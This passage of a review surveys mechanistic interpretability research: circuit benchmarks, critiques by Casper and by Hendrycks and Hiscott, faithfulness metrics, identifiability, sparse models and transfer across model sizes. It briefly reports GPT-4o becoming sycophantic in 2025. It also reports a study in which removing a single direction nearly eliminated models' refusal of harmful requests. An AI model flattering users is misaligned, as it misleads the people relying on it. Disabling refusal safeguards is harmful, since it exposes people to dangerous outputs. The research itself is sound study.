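A high CPR means that the method finds the parts that help the model do the task. A low CMD means that the method's circuits behave like the full model, including the effects of any parts that hurt its performance. Leaving the negative name movers out of the IOI circuit, for example, can push $f$ above 1, which improves CPR but worsens CMD.

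The other half of MIB tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular variable, such as a step in a proposed algorithm. A method that learns from labelled examples did best, while features from sparse autoencoders were no better than the model's neurons. Mueller and colleagues took the clear differences between methods as a sign of real progress in the field, but all four tasks have short answers that a program can score.

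Researchers still use the old cases. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tests methods for recovering circuits on IOI, the greater-than task and acronyms, all in GPT-2 small, and on the docstring task in the four-layer model without MLPs. *The Discrete-Log Clock* and several other 2026 papers analyse modular arithmetic in very small networks. Some of this reuse is reasonable, because a new method is easier to test on a circuit that other people have already mapped. Complaints now come from inside the field as well. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) lists "oversimplified setups" among the field's failings, including the habit of studying a single next token.

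The methods, however, are varied. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of research on how language models handle syntax, found more than 80 methods in 140 mechanistic papers.

### Problems that a person could solve first

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argued in detail against this concentration in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a 2023 series of 12 posts. He argued that if interpretability is supposed to help make highly capable AI safe where the stakes are high, it should be producing tools that work on real problems, and he saw few such tools.

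He was criticizing a small community of AI safety researchers with close personal ties, and its preference for circuits. He had recently helped write a much broader survey of interpretability, *Toward Transparent AI* by Räuker and colleagues (2022). In *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, he wrote that only one of the survey's 21 subsections was about circuits and only four drew largely on that community's work. He thought the community's isolation led its members to repeat research under new names. For example, the work on polysemantic neurons and superposition overlapped with a literature on "entanglement" that went back to 2012.

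Casper complained that the best-known circuit papers neither explained how the researchers had picked their tasks nor argued that the tasks mattered for safety. He suggested that a team could try many tasks and write up the one with a tidy circuit, which would resemble p-hacking, or running many statistical tests and reporting whichever one succeeds. He gave no evidence that any team had done this. He also overstated his complaint, since Wang and colleagues did give reasons for choosing IOI, including that the task has an interpretable algorithm.

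That reason leads to his main objection. Casper divides mechanistic research into two steps, proposing what a network does and testing the proposal. He considers the first step the hard one and compares it to program synthesis, the task of automatically writing a program from a description of what it should do, which has never scaled well to large problems. A person can do this step in a few minutes for tasks like IOI, but people train neural networks because they can't write down a program for the problem. Success on a task with an obvious solution is therefore evidence that researchers can test a proposal, but little evidence that they can come up with one.

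This argument is persuasive for IOI but less so for modular addition, where the network used sines and cosines instead of the obvious method. Even there, researchers could draw on existing mathematics, whereas no textbook is likely to describe how a model decides to deceive someone.

Casper also tested the published IOI algorithm on a prompt that doesn't follow the templates. In it, Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, and the prompt ends with "So Bob gave a gift of roller skates to". The algorithm lists the names and drops any that occur twice. Bob and Charlie both occur twice, so it outputs Alice. Casper found that GPT-2 small correctly predicts Charlie.

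This one sentence shows that "indirect object identification" is too broad a name for what Wang and colleagues explained, though it can't show that their circuit is wrong for the sentences they studied. GPT-2 small can identify indirect objects in at least some cases where their algorithm fails, so it must have another way of doing it, which the 15 templates would not reveal. In Casper's view, the researchers had selected the task as well as the examples.

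The remaining objection is that experts found these circuits by hand, over many experiments, in networks far smaller than the ones people use. Casper concluded that automating the proposal of explanations was the only mechanistic work the safety community should prioritise. One reader thought this set the bar too high, because people and software can share the work. The reader suggested that human labour should stay constant or grow with the logarithm of the network's size. A model a thousand times as large as GPT-2 small would take a thousand times as much labour if labour were proportional to the number of parameters, but only about 37% more if it were proportional to the logarithm of that number.

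However, automation brings back a problem with the testing step. A program can search for a circuit by deleting whatever a model doesn't need for a task, but what remains may not be a mechanism the model uses. Casper cites an experiment by Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), who took networks with random parameters and removed the parameters that hurt performance. The remaining parts could do the task, although no training had set their values. Casper conceded to a reader that such a subnetwork might generalise to new inputs, but argued that a part that does something in isolation doesn't necessarily do the same thing inside the full network.

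### How much exploratory work is too much?

The most direct reply to Casper came from a reader who wrote that "there are a huge number of cases in science" where toy problems had led to theories that helped with real ones. The reader added that understanding small mechanisms in depth can be useful in ways that are hard to foresee. Casper had "no qualms" with the general point but doubted that it applied here. He argued that a toy problem whose answer a person can guess lacks what makes the real one hard. He also thought that such work should eventually lead to competitive tools, and he saw no clear trend toward them after six years of research on circuits.

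Casper's position is milder than his harshest sentences suggest. He called the circuits research valuable and foundational to his thinking. He thought Nanda and colleagues had been thorough enough to leave little doubt about how their network worked, and he praised the ablation tests by Wang and colleagues. He wanted exploratory work on toy models to continue, as long as researchers presented it as exploratory and could explain how it might lead to something practical. He objected that such work made up most of the field's effort.

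The two sides disagree mainly about how much of the research should focus on small models and hand-picked circuits, and about how long basic research should go on before it has to prove useful. The scientific precedents don't settle this, because people remember the toy problems that led to advances and forget the rest. A list of successes therefore doesn't show how often the strategy works.

Casper proposed benchmarks that would measure whether an explanation helps someone predict how a model will handle new inputs, edit the model to change what it does, or replace it with a simpler program. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) appeared two years later, but it mostly doesn't measure these uses. A method can do well on MIB by finding the components behind indirect object identification (IOI), even if it doesn't help anyone predict, edit, or replace the model.

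### Too complex for a short description

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that harder tasks would not solve the problem, because they doubt that the approach can succeed on them. They argue that a modern AI model is a complex system, with a huge number of parts joined by many weak, nonlinear connections, and that no single part displays the behaviour of the whole. Scientists usually study such systems from the top down. Meteorologists do not forecast the weather by following individual molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron.

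They also argue from compression. An advanced model's parameters fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might take up a kilobyte, which is at least a billion times smaller. If so short a description captured what the model does, they reason, developers could have built a far smaller model in the first place. A short description must therefore leave things out, mostly unusual situations that no simple rule covers, and the danger often lies in those situations.

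This argument against explaining a whole model in a paragraph is hard to answer, but circuit researchers usually attempt much less. Wang and colleagues described one behaviour of GPT-2 small, and a short account of one behaviour doesn't imply that the whole model could be shorter. The point about edge cases still applies to these narrower claims. "Drop the name that occurs twice" is a good rule for the templates, but it fails on Casper's sentence about Charlie. Barez and colleagues agree that translating a network into terms a person can follow always loses information, and say it is unclear how much is lost or how much that matters.

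In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the linguist Potts (2025) responds to the general claim that the best models are too complex to explain, though he does not name Hendrycks and Hiscott. He argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that complexity has not discouraged biologists. He accepts that current methods may fail, but sees this as a reason to look for better ones.

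Interpretability researchers can examine every part of a network, an advantage biologists lack, but the long dispute over modular addition shows that this access helps only to a point. Biologists work at many levels at once, from molecules to populations, which is close to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend.

They prefer a top-down method called representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. It identifies patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, then strengthens or weakens them. In support of this method, they note that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that how the parts work together matters more than any one of them. The two approaches overlap, since mechanistic researchers also use probes and steering. A reader of the essay described a study that used a mechanistic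 tool, sparse autoencoders, but whose results support larger units of explanation. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, 13 of 15 autoencoder features had almost no effect when removed individually, while three groups of features that tended to be active together had two to seven times the effect of the best single feature.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also judge that the field's returns have been "roughly nonexistent" after more than a decade. Some of their evidence is about other kinds of research, such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that influence a model but do not describe its internal mechanism. The Chinchilla study is more relevant because it applied circuit analysis to a large model. After months of intensive work, the researchers found components that appeared to be involved in a specific task, but these did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

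Potts thinks it is unfair to call the research useless overall, and cites new model designs that grew out of the discovery of induction heads. He largely accepts the criticism when it comes to safety. In 2025 a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. People noticed from its behavior, and OpenAI corrected it by changing the later stages of its training and its standing instructions. Potts writes that, as far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit for the sycophancy or needed one to fix it. He advises his colleagues to work more on problems that matter in themselves and less on toy problems that only illustrate a method.

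## Do these circuits survive closer testing?

Researchers have put the best-known circuits through many tests, and they have found more fault with the scores used to judge the circuits and with claims that they are complete than with the circuits themselves. A circuit can fail a test because the model does the task some other way, in which case the circuit is wrong. It can also fail because the score is a poor measure of whether a circuit is right, or because the circuit is real but leaves out other parts that matter, in which case only the claim that it is complete is wrong.

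### Better than chance, but not exact

A faithfulness of 87% is hard to judge without knowing how a random piece of the model would score. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed tests that include this comparison and applied them to six circuits. Four were the circuits for indirect object identification (IOI), greater-than, docstrings and induction. The other two were controls from tiny transformers made with Tracr, which compiles a program directly into a transformer's weights, so the researchers knew the right circuit in advance.

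They began with three strict tests, each based on what a perfect circuit would do.

| Test | What a perfect circuit would do | Which of the four passed |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outscore each other on a random prompt | None |
| Independence | With the circuit knocked out, the rest of the model's score on a prompt has no relation to the full model's score | Induction |
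| Minimality | Removing any connection matters more than removing one that the researchers had added at random | Induction, docstrings |

The two compiled circuits behaved as expected. Of the other circuits, those that passed at least one test came from toy transformers, and the two that passed none, IOI and greater-than, came from GPT-2 small. Passing a test is weaker evidence than it looks, because Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real fault.

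Part of the trouble was that the circuits included unnecessary connections. The researchers could delete about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the IOI circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. But both circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. The tests therefore undermine any claim that these circuits are exact or complete, but they also make it very unlikely that the circuits are arbitrary pieces of the network.

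When the replacement activations came from a matching prompt, knocking out the IOI or greater-than circuit did more damage than knocking out the entire model. This odd result disappeared when the researchers used zeros instead. The apparent importance of a circuit therefore depended on what replaced its activations.

### What a faithfulness score measures

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, studied how a circuit's test results depend on the testing method. A researcher has to decide whether to remove whole components or single connections, what to replace them with, and whether to do so at every word or only at some. Miller and colleagues compared seven published studies and found that no two made all the same choices.

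The choices greatly affected the IOI circuit's score. Wang and colleagues had described a set of connections but tested it by knocking out whole heads, which gave the 87%. When Miller and colleagues instead removed the connections outside the circuit, at the word positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Using activations from a single contrast sentence instead of an average lowered the scores, as did ignoring word positions. Across the combinations, scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%.

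A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average across prompts before or after dividing its logit differences by the full model's. If the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2, averaging first gives 2 out of 2.5, or 80%. Dividing first gives 50% on one prompt and 200% on the other, which average 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gives the lower figure for their circuit too.

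Scores for individual prompts also varied widely. A few were in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. This is a problem for the circuit as well as the metric, because an explanation of how GPT-2 small does the task should hold for each prompt.

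Most of their other results concern the metric. A compiled Tracr model shows why there may be no single right score. The model computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its attention heads receives a signal about each character's position, which is the same for every text of a given length. Replacing this signal with the one from another text of the same length changes nothing, so the connection seems unnecessary. Replacing it with zeros breaks the model, so the connection seems essential. Both results are correct, because the first experiment takes knowledge of position for granted and the second treats it as part of the task.

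Earlier researchers had tested three automated methods for finding circuits. The methods replaced activations with those from other texts, but the researchers graded them against the circuit that results from replacing activations with zeros. All three appeared to miss parts of the correct circuit. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement for both the methods and the grading, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

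A score that depends on the procedure could still be useful if it ranked circuits correctly. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, from October 2026, tests whether it does. The researchers started with published circuits and made rivals of the same size by replacing anywhere from one component to 75% of the circuit with components from outside it. They gave each circuit a standard faithfulness score, based on how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's. They then measured how often each circuit gave the full model's answer (or, for greater-than, a valid year) on 100 unseen prompts. A misranking occurs when the circuit with the better faithfulness score does worse on the unseen prompts.

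The table shows how often this happened when the researchers compared rivals with one another.

| Task | Replacement from other prompts | Replacement by averages | Replacement by zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6% | 25% | 20% |
| Greater-than | 4% | 6% | 53% |
| Docstrings | 6% | 13% | 19% |
| Acronyms | 8% | 20% | 34% |

When activations were replaced with zeros, the score for greater-than ranked pairs of circuits no better than chance, and in the misranked pairs the higher-ranked circuit was worse by 26 percentage points on average. When activations were replaced with those from other prompts, mistakes were rarer and the difference was usually only 1 to 4 points. The researchers also tested the score on artificial models whose true mechanism they knew. In the model with the worst results, using zeros, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 77% of the comparisons that involved the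 true mechanism.

The proposed explanation is that removing everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the parts that remain, so a circuit can score highly because it handles unnatural inputs well. To test this, the researchers restored some of the intact model's signals in 100 persistent misrankings, which corrected 96 of them. They had selected those cases, so the result shows that altered inputs can cause misranking, but not how often they do.

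This matters most for automated methods, which use such scores to choose among thousands of possible circuits. Among circuits that four of these methods had found on the same tasks, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13% to 24% of pairs, even with activations from other prompts. The original IOI circuit agreed with the full model on 99% of the unseen prompts. A circuit can give the right answers through the wrong mechanism, but this agreement suggests that the problem lies more with the metric than with the circuit.

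### Patching a route the model doesn't use

Heads and MLP layers hold many kinds of information, so researchers also try to find the direction in a component's activations that carries one particular kind. One method, distributed alignment search, uses training to find a direction that changes the model's answer as intended when researchers patch it. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can succeed even if the model never uses the direction.

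They explained the problem with a network that copies its input. For an input $x$, its three hidden neurons hold $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is

$$0\cdot h_1 - 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x.$$

The third neuron does all the work. The first has no influence on the output, and the second is zero for every input. Now take the run with $x = 1$, where the neurons hold $(1, 0, 1)$, and patch in information from the run with $x = 5$, where they hold $(5, 0, 5)$. Patch only along the direction $v = (1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which does not involve the third neuron at all:

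1. Measure how strongly each run's activations point along $v$. The results are $5/\sqrt{2}$ and $1/\sqrt{2}$, a difference of $4/\sqrt{2}$.
2. Add that difference along $v$ to the run with $x = 1$. This adds $(2, -2, 0)$, and the neurons now hold $(3, -2, 1)$.
3. Compute the output: $0\cdot 3 - 2\cdot(-2) + 1\cdot 1 = 5$.

The patch takes the difference between the two inputs from a neuron that affects nothing and uses it to switch on a neuron that is normally silent. Makelov and colleagues call this a dormant pathway. The output is then exactly what it would have been for an input of 5, which misleadingly makes the direction seem to carry the number.

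They found the same thing in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. A direction in one MLP layer appeared to represent which of the two names came first, and patching it reduced the logit difference by 47%. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching the whole layer, which ought to work at least as well, slightly increased the logit difference. They saw the pattern again in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, when they tried to change which fact it recalled.

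The IOI circuit itself survived. Makelov and colleagues also searched the residual stream, which every later part of the model has to read from, and found a direction that reversed the model's preference even after the same check. The S-inhibition heads write to this direction, as the published circuit would predict. The paper's results undermine one kind of evidence, that patching a direction has the desired effect, but leave this circuit slightly better supported than before.

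Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to the word "illusion". They applied the check to the toy network's third neuron, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Patching that neuron raises the output from 1 to 5. But part of its direction also counts as having no effect on the output, and after removing that part the patch raises the output only to 1.8. The check would therefore reject the correct answer. They also noted that the MLP patch changed at most 4.2% of the model's answers, which they read as a failure to find anything. (Atticus Geiger is an author of both the reply and the published version of the paper that it criticises.)

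The objection shows that the check isn't conclusive on its own. It doesn't vindicate the MLP direction, though, because patching the entire layer had no useful effect either. Makelov and colleagues themselves recommend evidence about what a direction does beyond its effect on the final answer.

### How many circuits fit the same behaviour?

Even if the score is sound and a circuit passes perfectly, another circuit might pass too. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data leave only one possible value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable in this sense.

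They used networks small enough to check every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, a logical function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps, including "either input, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit in the network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then found an average of 536 consistent ways to read each circuit's neurons as logical steps. They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for places in the network that responded to interference as they should if the network implemented that algorithm. Two candidate algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 different placements.

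The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of readings, at least up to four functions, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so a circuit can match it easily, while a language model offers far more prompts on which a wrong circuit could fail. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem may not carry over, but argue that anyone who thinks it disappears should show why. They found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Each circuit still works as a description, but the results undermine both the claim to have found *the* mechanism and the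 standard criteria for identifying it.

Researchers who want to predict or control a model can use any explanation that lets them do so, even if another fits equally well. Physicists similarly use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but predict the same results. An auditor who wants to know whether a model reached an answer honestly has a harder task, because two explanations that fit equally well could disagree about whether it did.

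*Same behavior, different mechanism* (November 2026) gives a more encouraging answer to one narrow question about IOI. He, Wu and colleagues compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same design that other researchers had trained from different random starting points. They used pairs of prompts that differ only in which name occurs twice. At the last word, they replaced the outputs of a few attention heads with those from the partner prompt, and counted a success if the model then preferred the partner's answer. They defined circuit size as the smallest number of heads whose replacement succeeded more than 90% of the time.

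They tried all 16,384 combinations of the 14 most influential heads in each model, on 2,048 pairs of prompts. They also tried every pair among all 144 heads. GPT-2 small needed three heads. Each of the five retrained copies needed two, and in each copy exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs was enough. For this question and this threshold, the answer was unique within each copy, unlike in the XOR networks. But the two-head result did not carry over to the original GPT-2 small, although all six models did the task with 98.9% to 99.8% accuracy.

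"Different mechanism" is a strong description of this result. The count covers only the heads that deliver the answer at the last word, and it jumps whenever a success rate crosses the chosen threshold. At a threshold of 95%, the five copies also differed among themselves, and one went from two heads to three and back during the second half of its training. All six models may still be finding the repeated name and copying the other one. The study undermines the assumption that researchers can map the heads once for a task or model design and reuse the list, but it doesn't undermine the list for the model they examined.

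He and colleagues also showed that sampling error can produce false claims about circuits. A researcher who relied only on the observed success rates from 100 prompts per candidate would have a 38% chance of accepting a claim that was false by half a percentage point. With 2,000 prompts, the chance was still 16%. Their alternative keeps testing until the evidence reaches a level fixed in advance. They applied it to seven newer models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. Before the final tests, they registered 223 claims of the form "at most this many heads are enough", and the tests confirmed 220 of them.

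Here too, models with equal accuracy differed. Three Qwen models recalled capital cities almost perfectly, but the one with 1.5 billion parameters needed two heads, while the smaller and larger ones needed three. The same procedure confirmed a claim about refusal in five models. Removing a single direction reduced the share of harmful requests they refused from 65–91% to at most 1.4%. Claims that a set of parts is sufficient, or that a direction is necessary, fall well short of explaining how the model works.

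A circuit found for one task may also not be specific to that task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components stay much the same across examples of a task, but that circuits for different tasks overlap heavily because they consist largely of the same MLP blocks. A researcher who finds that a set of MLP blocks is essential for one task may therefore have found parts that the model needs for nearly every task. Circuits made of individual neurons are specific to a task but vary between examples.

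### Models trained to have small circuits

Some of these difficulties might come from the models rather than the methods. In an ordinary transformer, nearly every neuron connects to every part of the residual stream, so a computation can spread over many parts. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to prevent this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by training small transformers on Python code and setting all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero.

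The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, an automatic procedure searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels that could still perform it while everything else was held at its average value. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

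The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. At the end of the string, an attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type. Removing the circuit from the full model ruined its performance, so the parts were necessary as well as sufficient.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list within a list. The average shrinks as the text gets longer, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would close too few brackets at the end of a long nested list. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence than a faithfulness score,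 because the researchers used the circuit to learn something about the full model that they had not built into the test.

The work still has the limits that critics complain about. The researchers chose three circuits because they looked simple and explained them by hand, which took about a day's work each. They say that weight-sparse models are very inefficient to train and unlikely ever to match frontier models. Keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still difficult. A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), looks beyond the selected circuits and reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights have an interpretable role on their own, far more than in ordinary models.

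A researcher on a fellowship programme at Anthropic then rebuilt the method with models trained on simple stories. The main result mostly held up. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and the circuits looked interpretable. But several experiments suggested that the circuits did not show what the full model was doing.

In one test, the researcher invented a nonsense task in which the model should continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. No model had learned this, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 parts that did it with over 95% accuracy. The real task it was based on, choosing between "he" and "she", needed only about 10 parts. The search could evidently build a new behaviour out of existing parts, much as earlier researchers had found working networks inside random ones.

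Some parts also worked differently in the extracted circuit than in the full model. One seemed to detect questions in the circuit but did not in the full model. An attention head that focused on the name in the full model spread its attention evenly in the circuit. Passing the test of necessity is therefore less reassuring, because a part can be necessary to the full model and still do a different job there than in the circuit.

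The clearest failure came from a simplified IOI task, in which the model has to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people. In every example used for the search, the two people were of opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by using the second person's gender and choosing the opposite pronoun. The researcher repeated the search 100 times, and 77 runs met the target. Many of the circuits from those runs gave the wrong pronoun almost every time when both people had the same gender. The full model put 81% of its probability on the right pronoun in those cases, so it could not have been using that shortcut.

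These results undermine the extracted circuits and the practice of judging them by size and accuracy alone. They are little evidence against training sparse models, as the researcher acknowledged. They also do not refute the particular circuits that Gao and colleagues explained, and the successful prediction about long lists would be hard to explain if the bracket circuit was an artefact. One important difference from the original procedure is that the replication replaced deleted parts with zeros rather than averages, because zeros gave smaller circuits. The researcher later thought that averages might have been more faithful, but with averages even the circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" needed about 100 parts.

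## Do findings from small models carry over to large ones?

Three things could carry over from a small model to a large one. A particular circuit could reappear, with the same heads doing the same jobs. A type of component, such as the name mover, could reappear elsewhere in the large model. Or a research method could work on the large model even if everything it finds there is new.

An exact list of attention heads is the finding least likely to carry over. In experiments by He and colleagues, retrained copies of GPT-2 small needed a different number of heads for IOI than the original did, even though all the models were the same size. Most of the evidence on model size is therefore about methods and types of component.

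### Familiar parts in new places

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for known circuits in Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes trained on the same text. They studied four simple tasks, including IOI and greater-than, in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using copies saved throughout training.

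They worked out the IOI circuit in the 160-million-parameter model and found much the same steps as in GPT-2 small. They then measured how much of each step's effect passed through the expected types of head, in that model and in larger ones. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for name movers, the heads that write the answer. Individual heads changed roles during training. One became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one after 30 billion, while other heads took over that role.

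Some details depended on the model. Larger models generally used more components, and the 160-million-parameter model had no duplicate token heads. Negative name movers lowered the right name's score in GPT-2 small, but in Pythia they lower the wrong name's score and so help with the task. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* describes a similar change in GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of GPT-2 small. GPT-2 Medium had all the types of head in the IOI circuit, but its negative name mover lowered the repeated name's score and contributed more to the logit difference than any other head.

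The same researchers also tested GPT-2 Medium on a task where the prompt gives the colours of three objects and asks for the colour of one. Of the 32 most important heads, 25 were the same as for IOI. The main difference was that "content gatherer" heads directed the name movers towards the object in question, whereas in IOI the S-inhibition heads direct them away from the repeated name. Circuits for different tasks don't always overlap this much; the greater-than circuit shared only 3 of its 18 components with IOI.

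GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three colours but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The S-inhibition heads were active but gave no useful signal. When the researchers forced these heads and the negative name mover to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7% with no new mistakes. The name movers also attended less to the wrong colours, as the IOI circuit predicts. This is good evidence that an explanation from a toy task can predict what happens in a larger model on a different task, though it isn't a usable repair, because the researchers had to know which colours were wrong.

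In still larger models, the two tasks shared fewer of their ten most important heads, with five in common in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, although several of the top heads were still name movers. This preliminary check covered only heads that act directly on the output.

### Multiple choice in a 70-billion-parameter model

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tested circuit analysis on Chinchilla as it answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They studied how the model picks the letter A, B, C or D once it has identified the right answer.

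Smaller versions of Chinchilla could not have been used to study how the model answers multiple-choice questions. The versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters scored 25% and 26% when they had to give a letter, about the same as guessing, while the 70-billion-parameter version scored 68%. Only the largest could do even the simpler task of saying which option matched a given word. The researchers suspected that the smaller models failed because multiple-choice questions were rare in the training data, rather than because the task is inherently hard for small networks.

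The methods did scale. Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP layers, and 45 of these components supplied 80% of the direct support for the right letter. When the researchers patched all 45 from one question into another, the model gave the first question's answer with most of its usual accuracy. Some of the 45 are "correct letter" heads, which attend to the right letter and copy it to the output. Other heads supply them with information about the text of the right answer. The content gatherers in GPT-2 Medium are named after these other heads because they do a similar job.

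Explaining what the correct letter heads respond to was harder. Lieberum and colleagues could reduce the information that sets these heads' attention to three dimensions without hurting performance, and they guessed that it represented "nth item in a list". Changing the punctuation between the options or removing the introductory sentence made no significant difference. But when random capital letters replaced A to D, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the effect. With numbers, the model did badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The heads therefore use information that is partly general and partly specific to the letters A to D.

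Hendrycks and Hiscott cite this study as a case where the explanation failed when the format changed slightly. Their criticism is fair for new labels but not for new punctuation. A stronger criticism is that the study explains only the last stage of the task, on six topics where Chinchilla did especially well, and leaves out how the model determines which answer is correct.

### Using a small model's circuit as a map

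If circuits in small and large models correspond, researchers could find one cheaply in the small model and use it to predict the other. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tried this with open models. They scored every head and MLP layer in the small model for its importance to a task and listed the scores in a vector $s_S$. A learned matrix $W$ converts these into predicted scores for the large model, and a function $\sigma$ squeezes each one to between 0 and 1:

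$$m = \sigma(s_S W), \qquad \tilde{A}_j = m_j A_j^{\text{normal}} + (1 - m_j) A_j^{\text{altered}}$$

Here $A_j$ is the activation of component $j$ in the large model, on the normal prompt or on one that lacks the relevant information. A component with a high $m_j$ keeps its normal activation. Training adjusts $W$ to change the large model's output as little as possible while few components keep their normal activations.

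The table gives results for simple questions about an object's colour. These are CPR scores from the MIB benchmark, so higher is better.

| Small model → large model | Random matrix | Transferred circuit | Circuit found directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1 billion → 3 billion | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3, 1 billion → 8 billion | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 |
| Llama-3, 3 billion → 8 billion | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
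| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion → 1.5 billion | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion → 3 billion | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5 billion → 3 billion | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 |

The transferred circuit matched the direct one only where the direct method did poorly. Elsewhere it scored at most half as much, and some of the Qwen results were barely better than random. The small model's scores did contain useful information, since shuffling them in the first Llama pair lowered the result from 0.48 to 0.27. But learning $W$ also requires experiments on the large model, so the result doesn't come from the small circuit alone. Matching layers by their relative depth did no better than a random matrix.

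*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) compares models that differ more in size and reports a more favourable result. Circuits in Llama models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters shared 67% to 82% of their connections, depending on the task. However, the study matched features across models by correlating their activations, which doesn't establish that the features have the same function.

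### Do large models add like small ones?

Addition offers the closest comparison between small and large models, because researchers have studied one-layer networks trained on modular addition in detail. Those networks represent numbers as points on circles and add them by combining their positions. Pretrained language models learn from ordinary text and have to produce regular sums rather than modular ones.

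Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found circles in three of these models as well: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and described the activations for a number $a$ with a straight line and four circles:

$$a, \quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}, \quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

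They called this shape a helix. Its periods suit decimal numbers, whereas one-layer networks settle on frequencies that look arbitrary. On the circle with $T = 10$, for example, 47 is at 252 degrees and 38 is at 288. The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is the same direction as 180. Every number that ends in 5 is at that position, including the answer, 85. All four circles repeat after 100, so only the line can separate 85 from 185.

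In GPT-J, patching in the fitted helix for a number raised the right answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for patching in the real activation. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring both numbers to the end of the prompt. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the MLPs combine the two numbers. They suspected that the MLPs use the trigonometric identities Nanda and colleagues had proposed, but later researchers dispute that step even in one-layer networks. The evidence was weaker in Llama.

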